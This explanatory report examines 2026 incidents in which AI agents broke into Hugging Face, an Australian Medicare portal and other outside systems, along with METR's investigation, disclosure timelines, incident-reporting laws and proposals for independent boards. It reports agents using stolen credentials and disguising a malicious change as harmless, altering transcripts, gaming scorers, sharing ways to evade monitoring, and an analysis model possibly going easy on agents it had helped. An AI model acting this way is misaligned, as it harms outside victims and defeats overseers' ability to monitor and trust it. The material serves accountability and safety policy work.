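To repeat the incident faithfully, researchers would need the unlocked model, the tasks, the agents' software, the contents of the message board at the chosen moment and the faulty version of Artifactory. Unless OpenAI saved a working copy of that version before removing it, a later experiment would have to use a reconstruction.

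### AI agents as investigators

Even at one million tokens each, the 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year (author's arithmetic), so METR gave most of the reading to agents running on Sol.

These analysis agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, rated what they found and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR did not have time to read much of the analysis from the three searches for large joint projects, team structures and sophisticated evasion of security checks. For evasion of security checks, it instead used examples from an earlier search of the smaller set.

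Some of the agents' mistakes were basic. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. When METR asked an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims turned out to be unsupported when checked. A search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten cases, of which METR judged only three to six to be real.

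Percentages from such searches also depend heavily on how the model interprets its instructions. The final search found that at least 20 percent of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50 percent. Neither figure is necessarily wrong, but a reader who saw only one would think it more precise than it is.

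METR was also concerned that Sol was too lenient towards the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and had described the change as a harmless diagnostic. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, which METR had review the case, replied that the first may have overstated the problem because other agents on the message board had approved the change, a defence that a human investigator would be unlikely to accept from accomplices.

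METR found no evidence that Sol had lied in its analysis, but doubts it would have noticed if Sol had. Sol had cooperated with other agents in the attack while knowing this was outside its task, and reading their transcripts might have encouraged it to side with them again. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, called the method "laughably unacceptable" if models really are scheming together, but said it may be fine for now.

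The criticism of the method is right, but it doesn't overturn the main findings. The counts of agents on the board and of messages came largely from simple text searches that a person could repeat. METR's staff also read many messages themselves, along with selected parts of many transcripts, and the passages they quote are damning enough. In some of these passages, agents admitted that the attack was wrong, which a model trying to protect its fellow agents would have had reason to hide.

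METR's findings of few or no examples are more open to error than the examples it did find. It found that agents only rarely thought about deceiving humans, and that none tried to warn anyone. A person can check an example that a search turns up, but to conclude that a behavior was rare or absent, METR had to trust that Sol hadn't overlooked or excused anything.

METR's manual checks could only partly make up for this. Messages and snippets of reasoning were hard to understand without the surrounding context. The analysis agents had also chosen most of the passages that METR's staff read, so checking those passages could reveal where Sol had misread them but not what it had left out. METR also read some random passages but does not say how many.

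A more independent AI reviewer could still make mistakes, as Anthropic found when Mythos 5's written reasoning misled its monitor.

### Keeping and checking better records

Developers will have to do some of this work before an incident. They should write transcripts, network logs and server data to storage that the agents under test have no credentials for, and keep at least one copy outside the organisation's main network. They should also compute a cryptographic fingerprint of each file when they save it, so that an investigator can later recompute it and check that the file has not changed. Transcripts should also record the exact time of each action, because METR had to spend part of its few days reconstructing these times.

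*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommended a year before the incident that developers keep certain information and give it to investigators on request: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools an agent uses. METR received plenty of logs but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so it could not check for itself whether the logs were complete.

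When a developer hands over transcripts, it should state how it chose them and how many it left out. The investigator can then test the selection by tracing a random sample of events from another source. A larger sample than METR's would take little extra work. If METR had traced 297 of 300 messages, the same 99 percent, the lower end of the confidence interval would have been about 97 percent instead of 94.6 percent (author's arithmetic).

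People should read random stretches of transcript, with enough context to understand them, before they see the AI's verdict. Some of these stretches should come from material in which the AI found nothing, as in a search for missed incidents. Six days was too short for much of this, but METR could have commissioned it afterwards if OpenAI had let METR's staff keep access to the transcripts.

A second model, from a different developer and with no part in the incident, should repeat the most important searches, because it is less likely to share the first model's blind spots or biases. METR also used GPT-5.6 Terra to sort messages by topic, but Terra belongs to the same family as Sol. OpenAI would understandably refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor, but it could run an open-weight model on its own machines. Investigators could then focus on the passages where the two models' results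 differ.

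## Telling victims, authorities and the public: practice and law

When a model has broken into an organisation's systems, that organisation needs to know quickly, because it may have to replace passwords and warn its own customers. In several of the 2026 cases, the affected organisation did not know that anything had happened. Developers that had found an incident took from a few hours to at least four weeks to tell the affected party. The main AI laws in force that year set deadlines for telling authorities but none for telling victims.

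### How long the notices took

The table gives the dates for the main cases, all in 2026. Dates for the Medicare case are Australian.

| Case | Harm | Developer found out | Notice to affected parties | Notice to authorities | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face contacted the FBI | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
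| Anthropic: first three incidents | April to July | 24 July | 27 July, with one of the three still out of reach on 30 July | None mentioned in Anthropic's report | 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | None reported | 9 September |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Australia's signals intelligence agency knew from 15 September | 24 September, by the Australian government |
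| OpenAI: German wiki | From 24 May | Possibly 21 June; officials knew weeks before September | None reported | None reported | 4 September by Reuters, 5 September by OpenAI |

OpenAI was quickest in the Hugging Face case. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced its break-in, OpenAI contacted the company only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. When OpenAI found evidence implicating its own agents on 20 July, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. By then, the attack had been over for a week. OpenAI had little to gain from waiting, because Hugging Face had already gone public and, according to the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler, had contacted the FBI.

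Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations in its first three incidents and six days to publish. It deserves more credit than OpenAI for speaking up, because it could have stayed silent more easily. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything. Anthropic left the organisations' names out of its report and, to protect them, released only one transcript. The victims may well have preferred this, but it gave readers less to check.

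Anthropic took longer to disclose the fourth incident. It had notified everyone affected by the time it disclosed the incident on 9 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. It had found the incident in August, so disclosure took between 9 and 39 days (the author calculated this and the other intervals in this section).

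### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI was much slower to tell the Australian government. In June, an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards of the public products was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

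Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened after the breach, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of past training and evaluation runs. The team emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days after documenting the break-in and 83 days after it happened. OpenAI published its long report on Hugging Face between 12 August and 10 September.

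OpenAI sent the email to an address where the public can report security flaws. The email described a "security vulnerability", explained that an OpenAI model had used it to read internal program files and settings, and offered a briefing and evidence. Services Australia's security team found the email in a routine sweep almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident as low impact and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

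A public inbox is the right place to report a flaw that a researcher has found but not exploited. OpenAI's model had exploited a flaw to get in, so OpenAI should have phoned the agency's security chief, or at least made sure that someone had read the email. OpenAI had shown in July that it could contact an affected company within hours.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the four-week delay: "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all," according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He added that investigators would also look at why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI responded that it had found no evidence of access to patient records and that its models had taken actions it did not intend. Its statement did not explain the delay.

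The Australian government then waited another 14 days before telling the public. On 18 September, Services Australia's security chief told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Such a request makes sense while attackers can still exploit a flaw, but the portal had already been offline for three days. By then, ministerial staff were also worried that OpenAI would announce the incident before the government was ready.

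### The German wiki

OpenAI did not disclose the DseWiki case until journalists reported it. DseWiki is a German site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Starting on 24 May, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents used the wiki to exchange ways around OpenAI's restrictions and answers to timed web-search tasks. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting pages, and the agents made backups.

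Researchers led by Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, found the posts in late August while searching the internet for traces of unauthorised agents. Reuters published the story on 4 September, 103 days after the first post, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

It is still unclear when OpenAI learned of the incident. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face (*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*, carried by The Indian Express). The wiki's records suggest that someone at the company knew sooner. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site as a person would, and the agents stopped editing the next day. Most likely, an employee found the wiki and stopped the runs. If so, someone at OpenAI knew 75 days before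 the public did. But that employee may not have told senior management, just as the staff who investigated the alert of 27 June apparently did not inform the leaders who handled the next crash.

Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI's public statement did not say what the company had known or when. Fortune also writes that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation or pressured employees to keep quiet. These denials leave open whether executives decided to keep the incident from the public.

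OpenAI explained why it had treated the two cases differently. It handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident, so it followed a standard response process and disclosed the incident promptly. It saw the wiki case as misalignment, a model acting against its developer's intentions, and said it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question". It reported findings of that kind in research publications, such as the reports that accompany new models.

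This distinction could explain why OpenAI didn't issue a security notice, but not why nobody wrote to the wiki's moderator, who was deleting the agents' pages by hand. Whether an outsider needs to be told depends on what happened to them, not on which of the developer's teams handles the case. OpenAI also knew its categories were inadequate. In its August report on Hugging Face, it had written that agents' behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

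On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites. Researchers believed these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face, because they had permission to use the web and did not need to escape. Around the same time, OpenAI said it was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways.

### OpenAI's new disclosure deadlines

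After the wiki story, OpenAI said that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*. On 16 September, it introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases, along with six new examples. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to disregard its normal constraints, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* adds that models hid errors and misused credentials.

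Under the framework, OpenAI will publish incidents that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12 business days. If the longer limit had applied to the Medicare case, starting on 12 August, the public would have known about it by 28 August, almost four weeks before it did.

OpenAI decides when an incident is ready for disclosure, though, so it largely controls when the six days begin. An analyst quoted by CBS News called the framework a step in the right direction but said the process "remains internal and voluntary". The deadlines also apply to publication, whereas an affected party needs an earlier and more detailed notice. A deadline counted from the day the developer first suspects an intrusion would be more useful for that purpose.

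In its August plan, OpenAI said it would clarify who has authority over major decisions during an incident, including who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate". This would help if OpenAI names one person who must decide whether to send them. The Medicare email suggests that in September either nobody had that job or the person who did acted slowly.

### What the AI laws require

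The relevant rules are the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, a California law, and a New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under each, the developer first has to decide whether an event meets the definition of an incident.

| Rules | What counts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | Under the Act, without undue delay. Under the code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
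| California's SB 53 | Death or bodily injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer by a model | 15 days from discovery, sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Four similar categories | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Department of Financial Services |

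**European Union.** Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents. The code of practice sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it, counted from when the company becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI is a full signatory, and the safety chapter has applied since August 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI's statement that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment was therefore only partly right. The Next Web concedes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any of the code's categories.

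California's SB 53 calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident". Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, lists three kinds: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The law also has a fourth category, which requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

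The threshold for a "catastrophic" risk is very high. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, puts it at injury to 50 or more people or $1 billion in damage. Under the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the risk must also take one of several listed forms, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user. An analysis by the California State Assembly adds that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage, so a developer's own stock market losses could not bring an incident up to the threshold.

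The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that both developers and members of the public can report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The wiki's moderator could in theory have filed a report if he had known whose agents they were. California exempts developers' reports from public-records requests, so the public can't find out whether OpenAI or Anthropic reported any of the 2026 cases.

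New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It brought some key definitions closer to California's but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists four kinds of incident that closely match California's.

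A report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly, and state whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. New York's attorney general can enforce parts of the law, but private parties cannot sue under it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. If it approved weaker federal rules, New York's short deadline might matter less.

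### How OpenAI decides what to report

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company tries to meet the Californian and European rules. An employee, an automated monitor, a regulator or a press report may alert OpenAI to a possible incident. The company then investigates, checks whether the event meets a legal definition, and reports it to the authorities if it does. It also considers whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable".

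An authority will usually see only the incidents that OpenAI has already judged reportable. Reporting laws normally work this way, and regulators in other industries cope because they can inspect records and punish companies that leave things out. But the evidence of an AI incident is often in transcripts that nobody outside the company has seen.

OpenAI's framework also describes one legal threshold loosely. It defines severe harm as including more than 50 fatalities, but MultiState's summary of SB 53 refers to injuries. The definition isn't meant to be exhaustive, but staff who used it as a checklist might dismiss an event that injured a hundred people and killed nobody.

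### Whether the Mythos 5 package was reportable

The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI is a good test of these definitions because nobody disputes the basic facts. It ran on 15 real systems and stole a security company's credentials, which the model used to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic identified the incident on 24 July. A five-day deadline would have expired on 29 July and a 15-day deadline on 8 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 27 July if its law had been in force.

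The analysis of how the laws apply to this case is the author's. Lowenstein Sandler compared the July incidents in detail but did not apply any statute to them.

California's harm thresholds alone would probably not have required anyone to report the incident. Nobody took the model's weights and nobody was injured. Fifteen infected machines and a break-in at one company are extremely unlikely to have caused $1 billion in damage.

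The deception category doesn't fit either. The internet connection was already open, so Mythos 5 did not trick Anthropic to get past its controls. It also wrote out its plans in a transcript that Anthropic could have read at any time. Its later answers to researchers were inconsistent, but Anthropic found no evidence that it was knowingly misleading anyone.

The exception for evaluations is therefore irrelevant, and it might not have protected Anthropic anyway. It covers tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, and Anthropic had designed this one to elicit hacking. If a developer argues that any hacking test prompts a model to get round controls, a regulator should reject that reading, because it would excuse nearly every incident of 2026. The encyclopedia entry on New York's law paraphrases the exception as "outside of an evaluation context", which is much broader than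 California's wording. If New York's exception were that broad, it would exclude most accidents in testing.

Anthropic would not have been exempt in California just because a model was unreleased, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment. New York also expects reports about unreleased models, since its form includes a question about internal use.

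The result could be different in Europe. Stealing credentials and using them to get further into a company's systems is a serious cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense, and Anthropic has signed the code. But the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the result depends on whether Mythos 5 was already on the EU market when the run took place. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials and would be hard to apply to a sandbox left open by mistake.

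If the five-day deadline applied, Anthropic's public report of 30 July came a day after it expired. The company may have told the AI Office earlier in confidence, but its report does not mention notifying any public authority.

The wiki case might fit California's law better than the break-in at the security company. The agents shared a method for disguising blocked requests as legitimate traffic, which comes close to using deception to get round a developer's controls. They were assigned to answer web-search questions, so OpenAI could hardly say it had designed the task to provoke this conduct. It could argue that posts on an obscure wiki do not show a materially increased catastrophic risk. That argument is reasonable for the posts themselves, but weaker for thousands of agents teaching one another to evade monitoring.

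### Data breaches and computer misuse

Data-breach laws generally place the duty to notify people on the organisation that holds their data, which can't meet that duty if it doesn't know about the breach. The company whose production data Opus 4.7 reached could not have started assessing whether it owed anyone a notice until Anthropic contacted it.

Lowenstein Sandler describes this as a problem of evidence. The developer holds the main record of what happened and may not look at it until something else prompts it to. A late search may delay the victim's decision about whether it has suffered a reportable breach, and may leave it unable to make a claim. The firm overstates the case when it says that the affected companies in both July cases had not identified the activity themselves. Hugging Face had found an intruder and called the FBI, but didn't know who the intruder was.

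The firm suggests that companies require notice of incidents in their contracts with model providers, evaluation vendors and sandbox operators, including incidents that begin in someone else's environment. This would help a developer's customers, but it would not have helped the security company whose scanner downloaded the PyPI package, because that company didn't know about the test and had no reason to sign such a contract.

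Computer-misuse offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and neither developer had told its models to attack outsiders. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if staff had seen a model attacking a real company and let it continue. People also disagree about what counts as an attack. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' efforts to tamper with the wiki amounted to attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed this.

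### Inquiries by regulators and legislatures

US state authorities acted early. The Next Web reports that 15 states demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face attack be preserved, and that California's attorney general was reportedly investigating. This was a sensible first demand, because OpenAI had rebuilt the compromised systems and encrypted the main model within days. Members of Congress had also written to Anthropic about its incidents.

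The position in Europe is less certain. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) says the EU is investigating, but doesn't name the authority or the legal basis. OpenAI has said it is working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide", and The Next Web asked whether the EU's AI Office was one of them.

Australia's public response has gone furthest. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies, and an inquiry there questioned OpenAI in October. The company admitted its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The case has strengthened the government's argument for AI safety legislation, which it plans to introduce in 2027.

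The existing rules gave Australian officials little basis for acting. According to a briefing for the minister on 18 September, the break-in had no regulatory implications, although a foreign company's AI agent had entered a government server without permission. The public learned of that briefing and much of the timeline because Senator Fatima Payman asked the government to release its correspondence. Reports filed under California's law would not be open to a similar public-records request.

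## Proposed rules for reporting and investigating evaluation incidents

The AI laws in force in 2026 set deadlines for reporting some incidents but left investigations largely to developers. That year, researchers, companies and members of Congress proposed rules on which incidents to report, how to grade them, what a report should contain and who should investigate.

### What developers should report, and when

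In September, Anthropic promised to regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, in addition to the system cards it issues with new models. It said it would have "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". Its October account of less serious cases, which included the false tip to the Philadelphia police, is the kind of publication this process should produce.

The promise will be most valuable if outsiders can apply the criteria themselves. They could easily check a rule requiring Anthropic to publish every case in which a model entered or changed someone else's system without permission. If a victim or a journalist revealed an unpublished case, outsiders could see that Anthropic had broken the rule.

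In July, Anthropic urged other developers to search their own evaluations. Several organisations have done so, though perhaps not because Anthropic asked. The request had no deadline or minimum scope, so an organisation can say it has searched whether it scanned a few hundred transcripts or hundreds of millions.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill by the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most capable models to report dangerous incidents to the Department of Commerce within seven days of discovering them, and would let them add details later, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The department would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents. The seven-day deadline is realistic, since Anthropic published its first three incidents six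 days after identifying them.

The bill's list of reportable incidents fits the 2026 cases less well. It includes models that try to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, and capabilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. Most of the list concerns possible future harm rather than harm already done. A model that broke into a small company through a weak password might not fit any of these categories. Adding unauthorised access to an outsider's system would cover such a case.

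Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require incident reports and the preservation of forensic records, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Preserving records may be the more useful requirement, because an investigator can ask for a better report later but can't recover a deleted log.

### METR's two scales

METR grades incidents by how the agent behaved. Its *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries, for example by breaking out of a sandbox. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to users.

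Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an agent in the lowest tier stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers, agents get around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier they resist an active human investigation or attempts to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7 then scores each incident within its tier. Seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7 itself, so METR should repeat the scoring with another developer's model.

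By June 2026, METR had catalogued 44 incidents, of which 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no case in which an agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. The next month, OpenAI's agents altered parts of their transcripts, but the alterations METR found were crude.

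The PyPI incident shows how the scales work (the placement is the author's). Mythos 5 found an email provider that PyPI had not blocked, published malware, and used stolen credentials to enter a company's database. The incident ranks well above the lowest tier for overreach, but below the top one because nobody tried to stop the model. It ranks near the bottom for deception because Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions.

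The word "knowingly" makes the overreach score depend on what Mythos 5 believed. An investigator who accepted its claims that it was in a simulation would give a much lower score than one who had seen Anthropic's September experiments. An incident's grade should therefore be provisional until someone has studied the model's reasoning.

The scales also leave out harm to third parties. Opus 4.7 did more damage than Mythos 5, but Anthropic found Mythos 5's conduct more worrying. That judgment is reasonable, though a victim would care mainly about the damage. A grading system for public use needs a separate score for harm.

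METR's catalogue can't show which developer has the most incidents. Of the 24 incidents that came from public sources, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards and three in an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models may have misbehaved more often, or the company may have published more. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

### What a report should contain

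*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups and proposes collecting the information needed to test them. System factors come from how the developer built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, a term the paper uses without assuming that agents think like people.

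In the PyPI case, Anthropic's decision to leave some alignment environments out of training was a possible system factor. The misleading prompt and the open connection were contextual factors. Mythos 5 made an error of understanding when it misread the evidence around it, and an error of decision when it continued despite the risk of harm.

The framework has no group for decisions by the developer's staff, even though the paper describes an aviation system in which organisational influences and unsafe supervision are two of the four levels of causes. Someone could fill in all three groups for the Hugging Face attack and still leave out OpenAI's decision of 27 June to let the test continue. The last row of the table adds an item for these decisions.

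| Information | Where the paper wants it | Anthropic's reports | OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model and version | In the report | Named three models; one internal model unnamed | Named GPT-5.6 Sol; research model unnamed |
| Prompts | Redacted in the report, complete on request | Described, with one transcript published | Left out; METR described part |
| Reasoning and actions | Redacted in the report, complete on request | One transcript published, with excerpts from others | Short passages and a detailed timeline |
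| Tools and how the agent got access | Basic tool details in the report, how the agent got access on request | Described the open connection | Described Artifactory and the shared login |
| Training and recent changes | On request | Published several training experiments | Described examples of rewarded cheating |
| Staff decisions | Not requested | Listed the checks that people missed | Gave dates of alerts, but not why the test continued |

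Anthropic's reports come closer to the proposal than OpenAI's, mainly because Anthropic published the transcript. OpenAI had far more transcripts and could not reasonably have published them all, but it could have published the prompt.

The paper also proposes that developers record software settings and random seeds, and give investigators enough access to the same model version to recreate an incident. OpenAI's encrypted research model shows why investigators need access as much as documentation.

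The paper recommends a default storage period for activity logs, which developers can extend for an investigation. It cites Anthropic's policy of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default as an example. That would be far too short for hacking tests, since Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August. Test logs also contain little or no customer data, so privacy is a weak reason to delete them.

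The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, published a common reporting framework in 2025. It has 29 criteria, including the type of harm, the people affected and the system involved. A standard form like this makes it easier to compare incidents across countries and industries. To explain why an agent attacked someone, an investigator would also need the logs and technical details listed in the agent proposal.

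The OECD's definition of an incident, which the paper quotes, is much broader than California's. It includes any event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly harms property, with no minimum amount of damage. Most of the 2026 break-ins would probably qualify.

### Near misses

The OECD uses the word "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. OpenAI's alert of 27 June concerned a hazard, because agents were already moving through the research network but had not yet attacked Hugging Face. Reporting it to someone outside the company that day might have led to closer scrutiny of whether to continue.

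A Senate bill by the Democrat Ed Markey would create a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* explains that organisations and individuals could report events that might have disrupted critical communications or commerce, or exposed sensitive information. Letting individuals report is valuable because it would give engineers another place to take a warning that nobody acted on.

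Anonymity will be hard to preserve because only a few companies train frontier models. Anyone in the industry could have guessed which developer was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. The reporting system could still help if it kept details confidential and published general warnings, for instance that agents can reach the internet through a shared package server. Other developers could then check their own servers without knowing where the warning came from.

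### Calls for a federal investigation

Several groups wanted Congress to investigate the Hugging Face attack itself. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter dated 31 July, asked for an immediate inquiry. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs. They called for hearings and a full investigation, including of OpenAI's culpability.

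After Anthropic's disclosure, Representative Lori Trahan also called for hearings. "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," she wrote, according to CFO Dive. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened his own investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He also demanded records of OpenAI's policies and its handling of rogue AI activity, The Next Web reported in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. These records could fill a large gap in METR's investigation, which excluded OpenAI's response to the warnings.

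Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wanted a permanent agency. In a September article for The Guardian, they argued that no government body had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had needed OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, which quotes the article at length, adds that the agents hid their behaviour from OpenAI's staff. METR's evidence does not support this as a general description, since the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer.

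### Invited evaluators, accredited auditors and a public board

An evaluator invited by a developer can start quickly and work alongside the people who know the systems, as METR did at OpenAI. But the developer can limit which questions the evaluator investigates. Before METR reported its findings, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted that METR's review would be brief and would not be a comprehensive root-cause investigation.

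METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower investigations to establish the basic facts sooner.

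Six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, with auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce, according to a news report on Rep. Lieu's website. Accreditation would limit whom a developer could hire. But auditors look for weaknesses before something goes wrong, and an auditor who had approved a company's controls would be a poor choice to investigate why they failed.

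The White House accord of 29 September also provides for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so an auditor could not use it to compel a company to hand over evidence.

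Markey's bill would create a public board with that power. CyberScoop's *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026) reports that the board could subpoena witnesses. The president would appoint its five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board would examine near misses and regulatory failures as well as attacks, and would have to publish its findings and recommendations. It could not assign legal fault or liability.

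A competing House bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would place a board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks. Republican Morgan Luttrell and Democrat Ritchie Torres introduced it on 18 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. This board would also have no power to enforce rules or assign liability. It would publish its criteria for selecting incidents and need a majority vote to open an investigation, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The vote is a weakness because members could avoid a case that was awkward for the government or a popular company. Arnold and Llerena's proposal for clear triggers would make this harder.

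### How an accident board gets evidence

The usual model for such a body is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It can issue subpoenas, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. Its investigators can also speak to employees and hire outside experts.

The NTSB invites the companies involved to join its investigations as "parties" and provide engineers who know the aircraft. Lawyers and insurers cannot represent a party. The engineers help establish the facts, and their company can submit proposed conclusions, but the board decides the probable cause. In 2018, the NTSB removed Tesla from a crash investigation after the company released information without approval.

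Manufacturers have good reasons to take part on these terms. They learn early about faults they may need to fix in thousands of other aircraft, and the investigation will go ahead with or without their help. US law also bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can still use the underlying facts. OpenAI and METR's arrangement differed because OpenAI could have ended the investigation by withdrawing access.

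A public AI board could adopt most of this. OpenAI's engineers would explain the logs and Irregular's would explain the test environment, but neither company could redact a finding just because it was embarrassing. The board could protect genuine trade secrets by publishing a summary and keeping the full evidence confidential, as Arnold and Llerena suggest in calling for legal protection of certain confidential information.

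### Where the comparison with aviation fails

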